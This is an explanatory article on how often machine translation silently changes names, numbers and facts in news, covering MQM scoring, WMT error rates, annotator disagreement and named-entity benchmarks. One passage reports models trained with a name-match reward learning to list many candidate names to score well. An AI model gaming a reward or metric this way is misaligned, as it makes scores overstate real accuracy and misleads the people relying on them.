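# How often AI translators change names and facts in news without anyone noticing

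## What is a silent translation error?

Machine translation is software that automatically converts text from a source language into a target language. The term "AI translator" covers the two kinds now in use. A neural translator is a neural network trained only to translate. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a general text generator that translates when a user asks it to. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 99.97% of users are not language professionals.

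A silent translation error is a fluent, plausible mistranslation that a reader without the source cannot detect. W3C's *MQM Terminology* separates fluency, which is whether the text is well formed in its own language, from accuracy, which is whether it carries the meaning of the source "with nothing added, deleted, or changed". Readers can see bad grammar on the page, but an accuracy error can leave a well-formed sentence with wrong but plausible content.

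### How the software writes a sentence

Both kinds of AI translator produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Most neural translators follow the Transformer design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and tested on translation into German and French. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, combines those numbers with the tokens it has already produced and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software takes a likely one, appends it and repeats. Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, write this as

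$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where *x* is the source sentence, *y* the translation, and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> the part of the translation that exists before token *t*. Take *x* out and an ordinary language model remains, one that continues a sentence smoothly with no idea what it is supposed to be translating. So two things push on every word: what the source means, and what usually comes next in good German or French.

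Miao and colleagues measured how much a translator relied on the source by subtracting a word's probability without the source from its probability with it. A large difference means the source determined the word, while a difference near zero means the word was about as likely without it. They blame near-zero differences for hallucination, which is content in a translation that the source does not support. Some of the problem came from the training data. One training pair matched a Chinese sentence about twins with different characters to an English question about how a mother kept the peace between two men. Training on such pairs rewards fluent text that ignores the source. When the team retrained its models to widen the difference and skip the worst pairs, human judges found the output more accurate and more fluent. Those models were small by current standards, but the formula still describes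 how a neural translator works.

A large language model usually has no separate encoder. The source sentence is in the prompt, and the model continues the text with a translation. It learned to continue text from enormous amounts of ordinary writing. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) gives the prevailing hypothesis that the model's translation skill comes from sentences that happen to appear in that writing alongside their translations.

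In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied the parts of language models that handle translation. They gave a model five example translations followed by a new sentence, then spoiled the examples, either by putting the answers in the wrong languages or by swapping in random sentences in the right language. Next they restored the model's attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, one at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct next word recovered. Very few heads mattered, about 5 of 1,024 in one Gemma model, and the heads that carried the choice of language were mostly different from those that carried the meaning. That suggests a model can write faultless French while losing the meaning, though the team did not test names or facts.

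Human translators also seem to trade fluency against faithfulness. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, scored 130,486 paragraphs from translated novels and found that more fluent paragraphs tended to be less faithful, in both human and Google Translate versions. The pattern was weaker for TranslateGemma, a newer model. This evidence is modest because software scored both qualities and the texts were novels, not news.

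### One sentence, five faults

Suppose a Polish newspaper prints a sentence that means, in faithful English:

> Brussels has not approved the €40 million loan that the European Investment Bank offered the port, spokeswoman Marta Keller said on Tuesday.

The sentence and the spokeswoman are invented. A named entity is a person, place, organisation, work or product referred to by name, and the sentence contains three: Brussels, the European Investment Bank and Marta Keller. "Brussels" is also an example of metonymy, using the name of one thing for another linked to it, because here it means the European Union's institutions, not the city. Each version below has one fault.

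| Fault | Faulty translation | Could a reader without the source notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted name | Brussels has not approved the €40 million loan that the **European Central Bank** offered the port, spokeswoman Marta Keller said on Tuesday. | Only one who knows that the central bank does not lend to ports |
| Wrongly expanded metonym | **The Belgian government** has not approved the €40 million loan that the European Investment Bank offered the port, spokeswoman Marta Keller said on Tuesday. | No, unless the article names the European Commission elsewhere |
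| Changed number | Brussels has not approved the **€400 million** loan that the European Investment Bank offered the port, spokeswoman Marta Keller said on Tuesday. | No, unless the right figure appears elsewhere |
| Lost negation | Brussels **has approved** the €40 million loan that the European Investment Bank offered the port, spokeswoman Marta Keller said on Tuesday. | No, unless a later sentence treats the loan as blocked |
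| Omission | Brussels has not approved the €40 million loan that the European Investment Bank offered the port. | No, though an editor might ask who said so |

The first fault is an entity substitution, in which the translation names a different person, place or thing from the source. The second is also an entity substitution, because it swaps the Belgian government and the European Commission. An omission is source content that is missing from the translation, and this one turns a spokeswoman's statement into plain fact. None of the five faults can be detected from the grammar. A reader has to use outside knowledge or notice that the article contradicts itself, and it won't contradict itself if the AI translator makes the same mistake in every paragraph.

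Some wrong names are easy to notice. Specia's guidelines for professional translators, *Critical error categories and examples*, give two mistranslated headlines. In one, "LG releases new smartphone" becomes "Samsung releases new smartphone". In the other, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, becomes "Beautiful Pichai". Specia counts both as critical errors, but only the second is obviously a mistake. She accepts a partly garbled name if the reader can still tell who is meant, and she allows 0 Celsius to become 32 Fahrenheit. She counts replacing "possibly" with "with certainty" as a critical error, even though no negation was dropped.

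The categories overlap a little. If the translation had added that Brussels refused "for the third time", that would be a hallucination in the everyday sense, an invention. A substituted name also fits the definition, because the European Central Bank is not in the Polish sentence either.

### What real readers notice

The right-hand column of the table comes from reasoning, and experiments with readers mostly support it. Martindale and Carpuat's *Fluency Over Adequacy* reports a 2018 pilot survey in which people reacted strongly to clumsy translations and much less to smooth ones that got the meaning wrong.

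Xiao and colleagues ran a larger test with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. To help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps, visitors saw a short Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two pictures matched. Some translations were faulty. For example, "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" was translated as an instruction to write them, which pointed to the wrong picture. Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error, while those with some Spanish noticed only the clumsy English. Visitors with no Spanish noticed no errors, not even bad English that other English speakers had been able to spot. Their confidence in their choices did not vary reliably with the type of error. The messages were single short sentences, and the finding about proficient readers rests on only 36 visitors.

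Seeing the source text does not always lead readers to prefer a more complete translation. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people a source text beside either an easy-to-read translation or one that kept more of the content. People rated the fuller translation higher for simple stories, but rated the two about the same for difficult literary and philosophical prose. The study did not include news, which falls somewhere between those kinds of text.

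### Errors against the source and errors in it

All of this measures a translation against its source. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) state in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* that accuracy means correspondence between the two texts, not factual correctness. If the Polish reporter wrote €40 million when the true figure was €14 million, "€40 million" is the accurate translation and the error is the newspaper's.

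Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found both translation errors and flaws in the source text when they checked machine-translated exam questions for *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. One English question had "terrestrial plants" where the writer evidently meant "planets", and the German version repeated this source error. Another question was about a shorter stopping distance, but the Danish version changed this to a shorter time, which is a translation error. People confuse the two. About 8% of the passages that professional annotators marked as translation errors overlapped with oddities already in the English. Anyone who counts errors in translated news therefore needs the original article and has to count its mistakes separately.

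### How experts score a translation

The usual scheme for that counting is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, in which experts mark each error in a translation with a type and a severity. They work through the text by segment, which is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. The types fall under headings such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. All five faults in the table come under accuracy. Lommel and colleagues set out four severity levels, with these default penalties:

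| Severity | Meaning | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect, for instance a significant change or loss of meaning | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted the scheme for research on machine translation. They dropped the critical level because they expected annotators to disagree about it, and defined a major error as one that may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. Each of the five faults would normally count as major. The major level also includes errors that readers notice, such as text that is "difficult to read", which the annotators'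 instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) class as major.

The penalties add up to a score, which can hide the errors that matter in news. A segment with a lost negation gets 5 points, and so does a segment with five awkward phrases. If the Polish article is 600 words long and the lost negation is its only error, it gets 8.3 points per 1,000 words. In Lommel and colleagues' worked example, a text fails above 10 points per 1,000 words, so the article would pass even though it reports the opposite of what happened. If the annotator calls the error critical, the score rises to 41.7 and the article fails.

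Much therefore depends on which label a rater chooses, and raters differ. In the Chinese-to-English part of the study by Freitag and colleagues, the harshest of six professional raters averaged 6.27 points per segment and the mildest 3.50, although they did not all rate the same documents. Lommel and colleagues conclude that scores for single sentences are too uncertain to mean anything. Freitag and colleagues do score single segments, but they average three raters' scores and then rank systems on well over a thousand segments. On either view, a large count of major errors is more trustworthy than any single judgment.

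One kind of automatic scoring compares the machine's output with a reference, a human translation of the same text. The other, quality estimation, uses only the source and the output. A reference makes some errors easy to find, but it is only one of many valid wordings, so a correct "Brussels" would look like a mismatch if the reference used "the European Commission". An article that an AI translator has just put into English normally has no reference, so quality estimation is the only option.

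COMET, xCOMET and MetricX are families of neural models trained to predict human quality scores, and each has versions that need no reference translation. A higher COMET score is better, while MetricX runs from 0 to 25 and a higher score means more errors. M-ETA measures only the share of names in a test that a system translated as one of the accepted names in the target language. A translation that got the bank's name right but lost the negation would get a perfect M-ETA score.

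### Errors per name, per segment and per article

Published error rates use different denominators. Suppose a translated article has 20 segments and mentions 12 different people, places and organisations, and the AI translator gets one of those names wrong in the same way in six segments. The error rate is 1 in 12 (8%) per name, 6 in 20 (30%) per segment and 100% per article. Counting every mention of a name separately would give another figure.

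A per-segment error rate also can't be converted into a per-article rate without knowing how the errors are spread across articles. If 2% of segments contain a major error and the errors fall at random, a 20-segment article has a 33% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>). If the errors are instead concentrated in articles where every segment is bad, as few as 2% of articles could be affected. The true figure is somewhere between. Freitag and colleagues found some clustering, with the systems they tested tending to struggle with the same documents.

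The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reports that 56.0% of its previous translation model's outputs contained at least one accuracy issue, in 5,000 samples of real-world text. This figure is hard to apply to news because a sample need not be a sentence or an article, the count covers issues of any severity, and a language model did the marking. The newer model cut the share of samples with mistranslations by 43%. Error rates for names also need careful reading, because a test made up of difficult names measures errors on difficult names only, and most names in a news story are not difficult.

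## How often does ordinary translated news contain a serious error?

The largest public counts of translation errors come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Each year its organisers give research teams and companies the same texts to translate, and people then mark the errors in the results. The main contest was formerly the news translation task and now also covers many other kinds of text (WMT, 2026). In 2024 the best systems made a major error in at most 2% to 34% of segments, depending on the languages, and the human translations in the same campaigns scored worse. Estimating the share of news articles with a serious error from these figures takes some arithmetic and a few assumptions.

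### How the campaigns count errors

Some WMT campaigns use MQM. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected ten such datasets from 2022 to 2024, and in nine of them a single rater judged each segment. The 2025 and 2026 campaigns used a quicker scheme, Error Span Annotation. Annotators highlight each faulty stretch of text and grade it minor or major, but don't record the kind of error. They then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100.

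*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examines the raw data from the 2026 campaign, the newest and largest. The data contain 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, and annotators graded 49.1% of them major. The category field is blank for every error, so the data can't be used to count wrong names. The 49.1% figure also doesn't show how often serious errors occur, because many of the marked errors can come from one badly garbled passage, and paragraphs without errors aren't counted.

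### How news scored in 2026

Kanojia and colleagues also entered their own system, PseudoRef, which collects translations of each text from many models and chooses among them using automatic quality scores. Annotators judged 2,130 of its news segments from 179 articles. At about 12 segments per article, each is closer to a paragraph than to a sentence. The news segments averaged 82.6 out of 100, with a median of 90, and 7.7% scored below 50. Social media posts and speech did much worse, with 20.2% and 29.7% of segments below 50.

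The 7.7% is only a rough proxy for the share of news segments with a serious error. A paragraph with one wrong name in otherwise perfect prose might well score above 50. A translation can also score zero with every fact right. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) estimate that 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic in the 2025 data were actually in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Annotators were instructed to give those translations zero, and did so although the content was accurate.

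PseudoRef was also weaker than the best entries. Annotators scored it within about 2 points of the six strongest systems when it chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind them when it chose one from a smaller open model. The strongest systems therefore probably translated fewer than 7.7% of news segments badly. However, fourteen of PseudoRef's sixteen language pairs start from English, and the other two are Czech to German and Chinese to Japanese. The campaign therefore did not measure its translations into English, such as a Polish article translated for a reader in London.

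Results also depend on how difficult the test texts are. The organisers subtitled their 2025 report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Berard and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as significantly easier than the 2026 one and mostly "solved" by the top systems.

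Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, measured how much translation scores can depend on the choice of text. They drew 100 English passages at random from the 2024 test and had five systems translate them into Czech, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Polish. Automatic quality scores averaged between 86 and 92 out of 100. They then had a language model write passages and repeatedly revise them to be hard for one particular system to translate. Scores for the four systems targeted this way fell to between 45 and 59. These scores don't count serious errors, but everyday news is surely closer to the random passages than to the deliberately difficult ones.

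### Human translators make serious errors too

WMT annotators mark errors in the human reference translation just as they do in the output of machine translation systems. Kim and colleagues analyzed these annotations from 2022 to 2024 and found that between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024.

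A segment counts toward the 87% even if its only error is a misplaced comma. Typos and punctuation slips were the most common errors that Kim and colleagues could sort into a type, at 143 per 1,000 segments, and annotators graded only about 1% of them major. The range also reflects how strict the raters were. The two language pairs with the most faulty human segments, English to Chinese in 2022 and Chinese to English in 2023, were also where raters found the most errors in the machine translations.

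The scores allow a better estimate of serious errors. A system's MQM score is its average number of penalty points per segment, and a major error costs 5 points. Even if every point came from major errors, their number per segment could not exceed the score divided by five. That gives a ceiling on the share of segments with a major error:

| Campaign | Human segments with any marked error | Penalty points per segment, human | Penalty points per segment, best system | Ceiling on best system's segments with a major error |
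|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew to English, 2023 | 30% | 1.18 | 1.33 (GPT-4) | 27% |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 87% | 4.86 | 2.10 (Lan-BridgeMT) | 42% |
| English to German, 2024 | 42% | 1.96 | 1.69 (Dubformer) | 34% |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 19% | 0.55 | 0.12 (GPT-4) | 2% |
| Japanese to Chinese, 2024 | 32% | 1.38 | 1.25 (Claude 3.5) | 25% |

The German campaign had two human translations, and the table uses the better one. The real shares are lower than the ceilings because minor errors account for some of the points and some segments contain more than one major error. The rows can't be ranked because each campaign had its own raters, guidelines and mix of texts, and news was only part of each mix. The systems are also old now.

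For English to Spanish, the human translation had 0.33 errors per segment, for a penalty of 0.55 points. If all the errors had been minor, the penalty would have been at most 0.33 points. Each major error adds another 4, so the extra 0.22 points imply roughly 0.055 major errors per segment, or one in every 18 segments. GPT-4's total penalty allows for at most one in every 42. This suggests that GPT-4 made fewer than half as many serious errors as the human translator, though only one rater judged each segment.

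In the 2026 campaign, by contrast, Kanojia and colleagues found that human translation from scratch scored higher than every system, whether they averaged the scores by segment or by document. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2026 texts were harder and the quality of a human translation depends on the translator. In news, the gap between people and machines was small. On 437 news segments, PseudoRef scored 0.3 points above humans who had corrected a machine's draft, well within the margin of error. Across all kinds of text, 10.8% of the human-corrected segments scored below 50, compared with 15.0% of PseudoRef's.

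### How many of the errors concern names

Only three of the MQM datasets treat errors in names as a separate category. In the others, annotators filed them under mistranslation. Kim and colleagues tried to recover the missing counts with simple rules, such as looking for a capitalised word in the marked text. They calibrated the rules on two of the labelled datasets and tested them on the third. The rules came close for English to Russian, estimating about 20 name errors where annotators had marked 21. For English to Spanish they found 8 of 15, and for Hebrew to English they found none of 55. Kim and colleagues then gave up on estimating the rest, which leaves these three:

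| Campaign | Names as a share of human errors | Names as a share of machine errors | Human name errors graded major | Major name errors per 1,000 human segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian, 2022 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 4 of 21 | 3 |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 15 of 15 | 24 |
| Hebrew to English, 2023 | 14.7% | 16.5% | 21 of 55 | 26 |

The last column is the number of major name errors divided by the number of segments in each campaign. It covers human translators only, because a share of machine errors isn't enough to calculate how many errors the machines made. It counts all major name errors, so the rate for entity substitution alone is the same or lower.

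Hebrew stands out for both human and machine translators. One likely reason is that written Hebrew leaves out most vowels, so a translator has to reconstruct a foreign name rather than just copy it. The Spanish result is based on 15 errors and could easily have been different with another set of texts.

In the human Spanish translation, names made up at least a fifth of the major errors but only 7.4% of all errors. The translation covered about 620 segments, so by the same ceiling as before it could have contained at most 69 major errors, and 15 were in names. The equivalent minimum is about 11% for Hebrew to English and 1% for English to Russian. Of the segments with a name error, 87% had only one, which is easy to miss in an otherwise clean sentence.

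### Hallucination counts

*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the biggest dataset on hallucinations in translation, with 350,959 translated samples in 38 language pairs. Professional translators marked the exact words that were hallucinated. Each language pair has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 samples, divided into sets for training, developing and testing software that detects hallucinations.

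The total is the number of samples, not the number of hallucinations. To measure how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use (the base rate), researchers have to sample translations at random from that use. Detector builders have good reason not to, because a detector needs many examples of hallucinations and a random sample might contain very few. HAT also has nearly equal numbers of samples per language pair by design, regardless of how much people translate between those languages. It is therefore best treated as a test bed for detectors, and a percentage from it should not be used as the rate in a newspaper. The same caution applies even more strongly to the 5,435 hallucinations in HalloMTBench, the stress test that *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) introduced.

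Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues came closer to measuring a base rate in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). They ran ChatGPT and the M2M family of neural translators on standard test texts in more than 100 translation directions. Hallucinations were generally rare on clean text, but in some directions the neural translators hallucinated in well over 10% of cases. Most of these hallucinations involved languages with little training data, or translation out of English.

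They also tried to cause hallucinations by taking sentences that the systems had translated well and adding spelling mistakes, capitalisation errors or a stray word at the start. ChatGPT and the three M2M models never hallucinated in five languages with plentiful training data, but their average rates were between 0.06% and 0.3% in seven languages with little data. All these systems are more than three years old, so the gap between the two groups of languages is a better guide to current systems than the exact percentages.

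Wrong names could still be common despite these low rates, because Guerreiro and colleagues count a translation as a hallucination only if its content is detached from the source or it repeats itself uncontrollably. A translation whose only error was changing the European Investment Bank to the European Central Bank would not count.

### How far annotators agree

Every rate so far depends on people noticing an error and agreeing on how bad it is. Almaghout and colleagues at Apple compared independent annotations of the same translations using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement was well below that in the 2023 MQM data, and below it for nearly every language pair and kind of text in the 2025 scores. One exception was Egyptian Arabic, where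 annotators agreed because so many translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic.

Almaghout and colleagues also checked whether two annotators marked the same words. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 for no matches to 1 for a perfect match, and they counted two marks as matching if they shared even one character:

| Marks compared | 2023 campaign | 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.45 |
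| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.23 |

If two annotators each mark 100 major errors and their F1 is 0.32, about 32 of the marks match and 68 on each side do not. Counting everything that either annotator called major gives 168 errors, while counting only the matches gives 32, so the same translations can appear to have five times as many serious errors under one rule as under the other. Some of the mismatches are mild, since the other annotator may have marked the same words as a minor error.

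Annotators agreed no better on the types of error that matter most in news. In the 2023 data, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslation, the category that normally includes wrong names, and 0.36 for omissions. Annotators also struggled to agree on which segments had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10 in 2023 and 0.47 in 2025.

The annotation method also affects the error count. Almaghout and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which annotators who started from errors suggested by AI marked 1.6 errors per segment, while those who worked unaided marked 0.5. Rates from ordinary campaigns are too low if the unaided annotators missed real errors, but the assisted rates are too high if the suggestions led people to mark things they would otherwise have accepted. A changed name should be less subjective than an awkward phrase because anyone can check it against the source, but a rater working through hundreds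 of segments still has to stop and check.

### From segments to articles

If errors fall independently, with a probability *p* in each sentence, an article of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of sentences contain an error, a 30-sentence article has a 26% chance of containing at least one. The same calculation works for the measured rates, with segments in place of sentences. The 2024 segments that Zouhar and colleagues sampled averaged 33 words, so an article of 20 such segments is about 660 words long. The 2026 news row uses 12 segments per article, the average in that campaign, where segments were longer.

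| Error counted | Rate per segment | Segments in the article | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1% | 30 | 26% |
| Major name error, human, English to Russian | 0.3% | 20 | 6% |
| Major name error, human, English to Spanish | 2.4% | 20 | 39% |
| Major name error, human, Hebrew to English | 2.6% | 20 | 40% |
| Any major error, GPT-4, English to Spanish | at most 2.4% | 20 | at most 39% |
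| News segment scoring below 50, PseudoRef, 2026 | 7.7% | 12 | 62% |

The rows count different things in different texts. Silent errors are also less likely than major ones, because readers can notice some major errors, but none of these campaigns measured how much less likely.

The weakest assumption is that errors occur independently, because they tend to cluster in the same articles. If 100 articles of 30 sentences each have errors in 1% of their sentences, there are 30 faulty sentences. Spread at random, these affect about 26 articles, but if they come in groups of three within an article, they affect at most 10. The percentages in the last column are therefore likely too high for a given error rate, and a newsroom would find fewer bad articles with more mistakes in each.

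By the same formula, a newsroom that wanted to keep the risk at one article in 20, with 30 independent sentences per article, would need errors to occur in no more than 0.17% of sentences, or about one in 600. Confirming that a system is that good would take a great deal of checking, because at that rate a sample as large as PseudoRef's 2,130 news segments would contain only about four errors, and two annotators might well disagree about which segments contain them.

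## How often are difficult names translated wrongly?

Ordinary test texts contain too few name errors to study closely. The three WMT datasets that label such errors contain only 91 in their human translations. Researchers can get more by building a test entirely out of names likely to go wrong. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large test of this kind, XC-Translate, which has about 50,000 short English questions spread over ten target languages. *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) then used it for a contest at SemEval, an annual workshop where research teams attempt the same language-processing tasks. In that contest, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, got about 47% of the names right without outside help.

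### Choosing names that differ across languages

The names come from Wikidata, a free database where volunteers record the names of people, places, works and other things in many languages. The 2024 team kept a name only if its English version differed by at least half from its French, German, Italian and Spanish versions. This removed names like "Berlin", which look much the same across Europe, and kept names that a translator has to know. J. D. Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye*, for example, is *Il Giovane Holden* ("The Young Holden") in Italian and *L'Attrape-cœurs* in French.

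GPT-4 then wrote a simple question of fewer than 25 words about each name. Questions avoid the false claims that a model may make when it writes statements. For example, "Is The Catcher in the Rye a book?" is harmless whatever the answer. At least three native speakers translated each question, another reviewed the result, and the translators listed every acceptable name for that sentence. The final test contains 49,606 items, ranging from 3,446 for Thai to 5,875 for German.

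### Scoring a name with M-ETA

M-ETA stands for Manual Entity Translation Accuracy:

$$\text{M-ETA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(e_i \in E_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of names in the test, *e<sub>i</sub>* is the system's translation of name *i*, and *E<sub>i</sub>* is the set of accepted names for it. The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 if *e<sub>i</sub>* is in *E<sub>i</sub>* and 0 if it isn't. In practice, the scoring software looks for any accepted name anywhere in the translated text.

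Suppose a system translates three questions into Italian:

- "How long was Mary of Burgundy married to Emperor Maximilian I?" The accepted name is *Maria di Borgogna*, and the system writes that. Score: 1.
- "Can you sing the chorus of the folk song Ring a Ring o' Roses?" The accepted name is *Girotondo*, but the system leaves the title in English. Score: 0.
- "What is the plot of The Catcher in the Rye?" The accepted name is *Il Giovane Holden*, but the system translates the title word for word, as *L'acchiappatore nella segale*. Score: 0.

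M-ETA is then 1/3, or 33%. The English song title looks odd in an Italian sentence but still leads a reader to the right song, while the literal book title looks like the name of some other novel. The title of a different Salinger book would also have scored 0. The share of names that fail M-ETA is therefore higher than both the share of entity substitutions and the share of silent errors.

The score can also miss mistakes because each item tests only one name. The first question tests Mary's, so a translation that got her name right but named the wrong husband, Maximilian II, would still score 1.

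A system can even score well by listing many names. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models by rewarding them whenever an accepted name appeared in the output. Without a length limit, the models learned to list one candidate name after another. The SemEval contest had some protection against this because it ranked systems on a combination of M-ETA and COMET, which scores the whole sentence.

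### Sentence scores and name scores

A team from the University of Alberta entered GPT-4o with only a prompt, and it got 46.7% of the names right, with a COMET score of 91.9. In a second entry, the team gave GPT-4o the correct names from Wikidata. It then got 88.1% right, but its COMET score rose only to 95.0. An editor who saw only the first COMET score would have had no reason to suspect that more than half of the names were wrong.

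COMET scores partly reflect whether names are right, since contest entries with higher COMET scores usually had higher M-ETA scores too. But systems with nearly the same COMET score can differ greatly in how many names they get right. The best system that had to find names for itself scored 91.8 on COMET, slightly below GPT-4o, and got 77.1% of the names right. Conia and colleagues (2025) suggest that fluency and coherence often affect COMET scores more than correct names do. Kim and colleagues found that none of the automatic metrics they tested could detect swapped names.

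Training a model to raise its COMET score can make it translate names less accurately. When Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its xCOMET score on general translation rose from 74.5 to 78.3, but the share of names it got right fell from 20.2% to 18.9%.

The 47% is an average over ten languages. The same GPT-4o entry got 57% of the names right in Spanish, 50% in German, 39% in Chinese and 25% in Thai, according to the contest's results page, SapienzaNLP's *Entity-Aware Machine Translation Leaderboard*.

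It is also the result of one team's prompt. Another team's GPT-4o entry got 39.5% in Korean, where Alberta's got 48.9%. That gap of about nine points is a better guide to how much a prompt matters than the results of a third team, whose entry got 33% in Italian but less than 1% in German. Its COMET score in German was only 63, which suggests that something went wrong with the output itself, not just with the names.

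### How a system looks a name up

An AI translator doesn't have to know a name if it can find it in a database. Conia and colleagues (2024) built a system called KG-MT to do this. "KG" stands for knowledge graph, a database such as Wikidata that stores entities and the links between them. KG-MT works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each Wikidata entry into a list of numbers, using its name and a short description. The description helps to separate entries that share a name, such as a novel and the film of it.
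2. The network turns the question into a list of numbers too. The software then computes how similar the question *t* is to each entry *e*:

$$s(e,t) = \frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

3. It takes the three entries with the highest scores and reads their names in the target language.
4. It adds each pair of names to the end of the question. A translator working into Italian would receive "What is the plot of The Catcher in the Rye?" followed by "The Catcher in the Rye → Il Giovane Holden".
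5. A neural translator, trained on examples in this format, translates the question. It also receives the entries' lists of numbers directly, and name accuracy was highest when it had both.

The search usually found the right entry, ranking it first for 85.9% of the questions and in the top three for 92.1%. With lookup, the neural translator NLLB-200 got 41.1% of the names right, up from 17.9%. GPT-4, a far larger model, got 25.3% without lookup. These figures are from 2024 and are now outdated, but they show how much lookup helped a small system.

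They also show that finding the name is only part of the problem. Even when the team supplied the correct entry every time, M-ETA rose by only 11.6%, so the translator often wrote something else despite having the right name in its input.

Retrieval helps much less if the search is poorly suited to the task. When Zhou and colleagues attached a general-purpose search model, not trained for names, to Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 23.1%, and in Japanese it fell slightly.

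The SALT team at SemEval took a simpler approach. Its software looks for any run of words in the question that matches a name in a database, then gives the corresponding name in the target language to a small version of NLLB-200. The software also raises the probability of that name's tokens during translation. This got 71.7% of the names right without a large language model, and 77.1% in a version that included GPT-4o-mini.

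### Systems that had the right entry and systems that had to find it

Many systems in the contest were given the correct Wikidata entry for each question, identified in advance by a person. A newsroom would not have this information, so these systems' results are best read as an estimate of what perfect lookup could achieve. The leaderboard flags these systems, but it also contains errors. Three rows, from two teams using different models, have identical M-ETA scores in every language, so at least two are almost certainly wrong. The flags and scores below are from the published results in Conia and colleagues (2025).

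| System and team | Had the correct entry? | Names right (M-ETA) | COMET | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B (Pingan) | Yes | 89.1% | 94.7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o with Wikidata names (Alberta) | Yes | 88.1% | 95.0 | 10 |
| Llama and DeepSeek with lookup (SheffieldGATE) | No | 89.8% | 93.3 | 4 |
| Lookup with GPT-4o-mini (SALT) | No | 77.1% | 91.8 | 10 |
| Lookup without a large language model (SALT) | No | 71.7% | 92.5 | 10 |
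| GPT-4o with a prompt only (Alberta) | No | 46.7% | 91.9 | 10 |

Across all ten languages, the best system given the correct entry scored 12 points higher than the best system without it. Having to find names lowered some systems' scores much more than others'. The Lunar team's Llama model scored 62.9% when it searched for entries itself and 87.3% when it was given them.

SheffieldGATE's 89.8%, the highest score in the table, covers only German, French, Italian and Spanish. On the leaderboard, Pingan's system averages 90.3% in those four languages and SALT's best system 79.8%. So in languages that Wikidata covers well, a good search did almost as well as having the answer. The test makes searching fairly easy, since each question is short and about one thing that is certain to have a Wikidata entry.

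Even the systems with the correct entry got about one name in nine wrong. Conia and colleagues say this is sometimes because the system uses a literal translation when the correct name looks too different from the English, and sometimes because it fails to fit the name into the grammar of the sentence. Pingan's results ranged from 81% in Chinese to 93% in Italian. The ten best systems in this group all scored between 87.3% and 89.1%, despite being built in different ways. This might mean that the test itself limited their scores, for instance because Wikidata's name for some entries was not one that the translators accepted.

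### When the same database supplies and checks the names

The people who translated the XC-Translate questions were given Wikidata's names as hints. This gives systems that look up names in Wikidata an advantage, because the accepted names are likely to include the ones they find. Reviewers could reject bad names and translators could add alternatives, which should limit this advantage.

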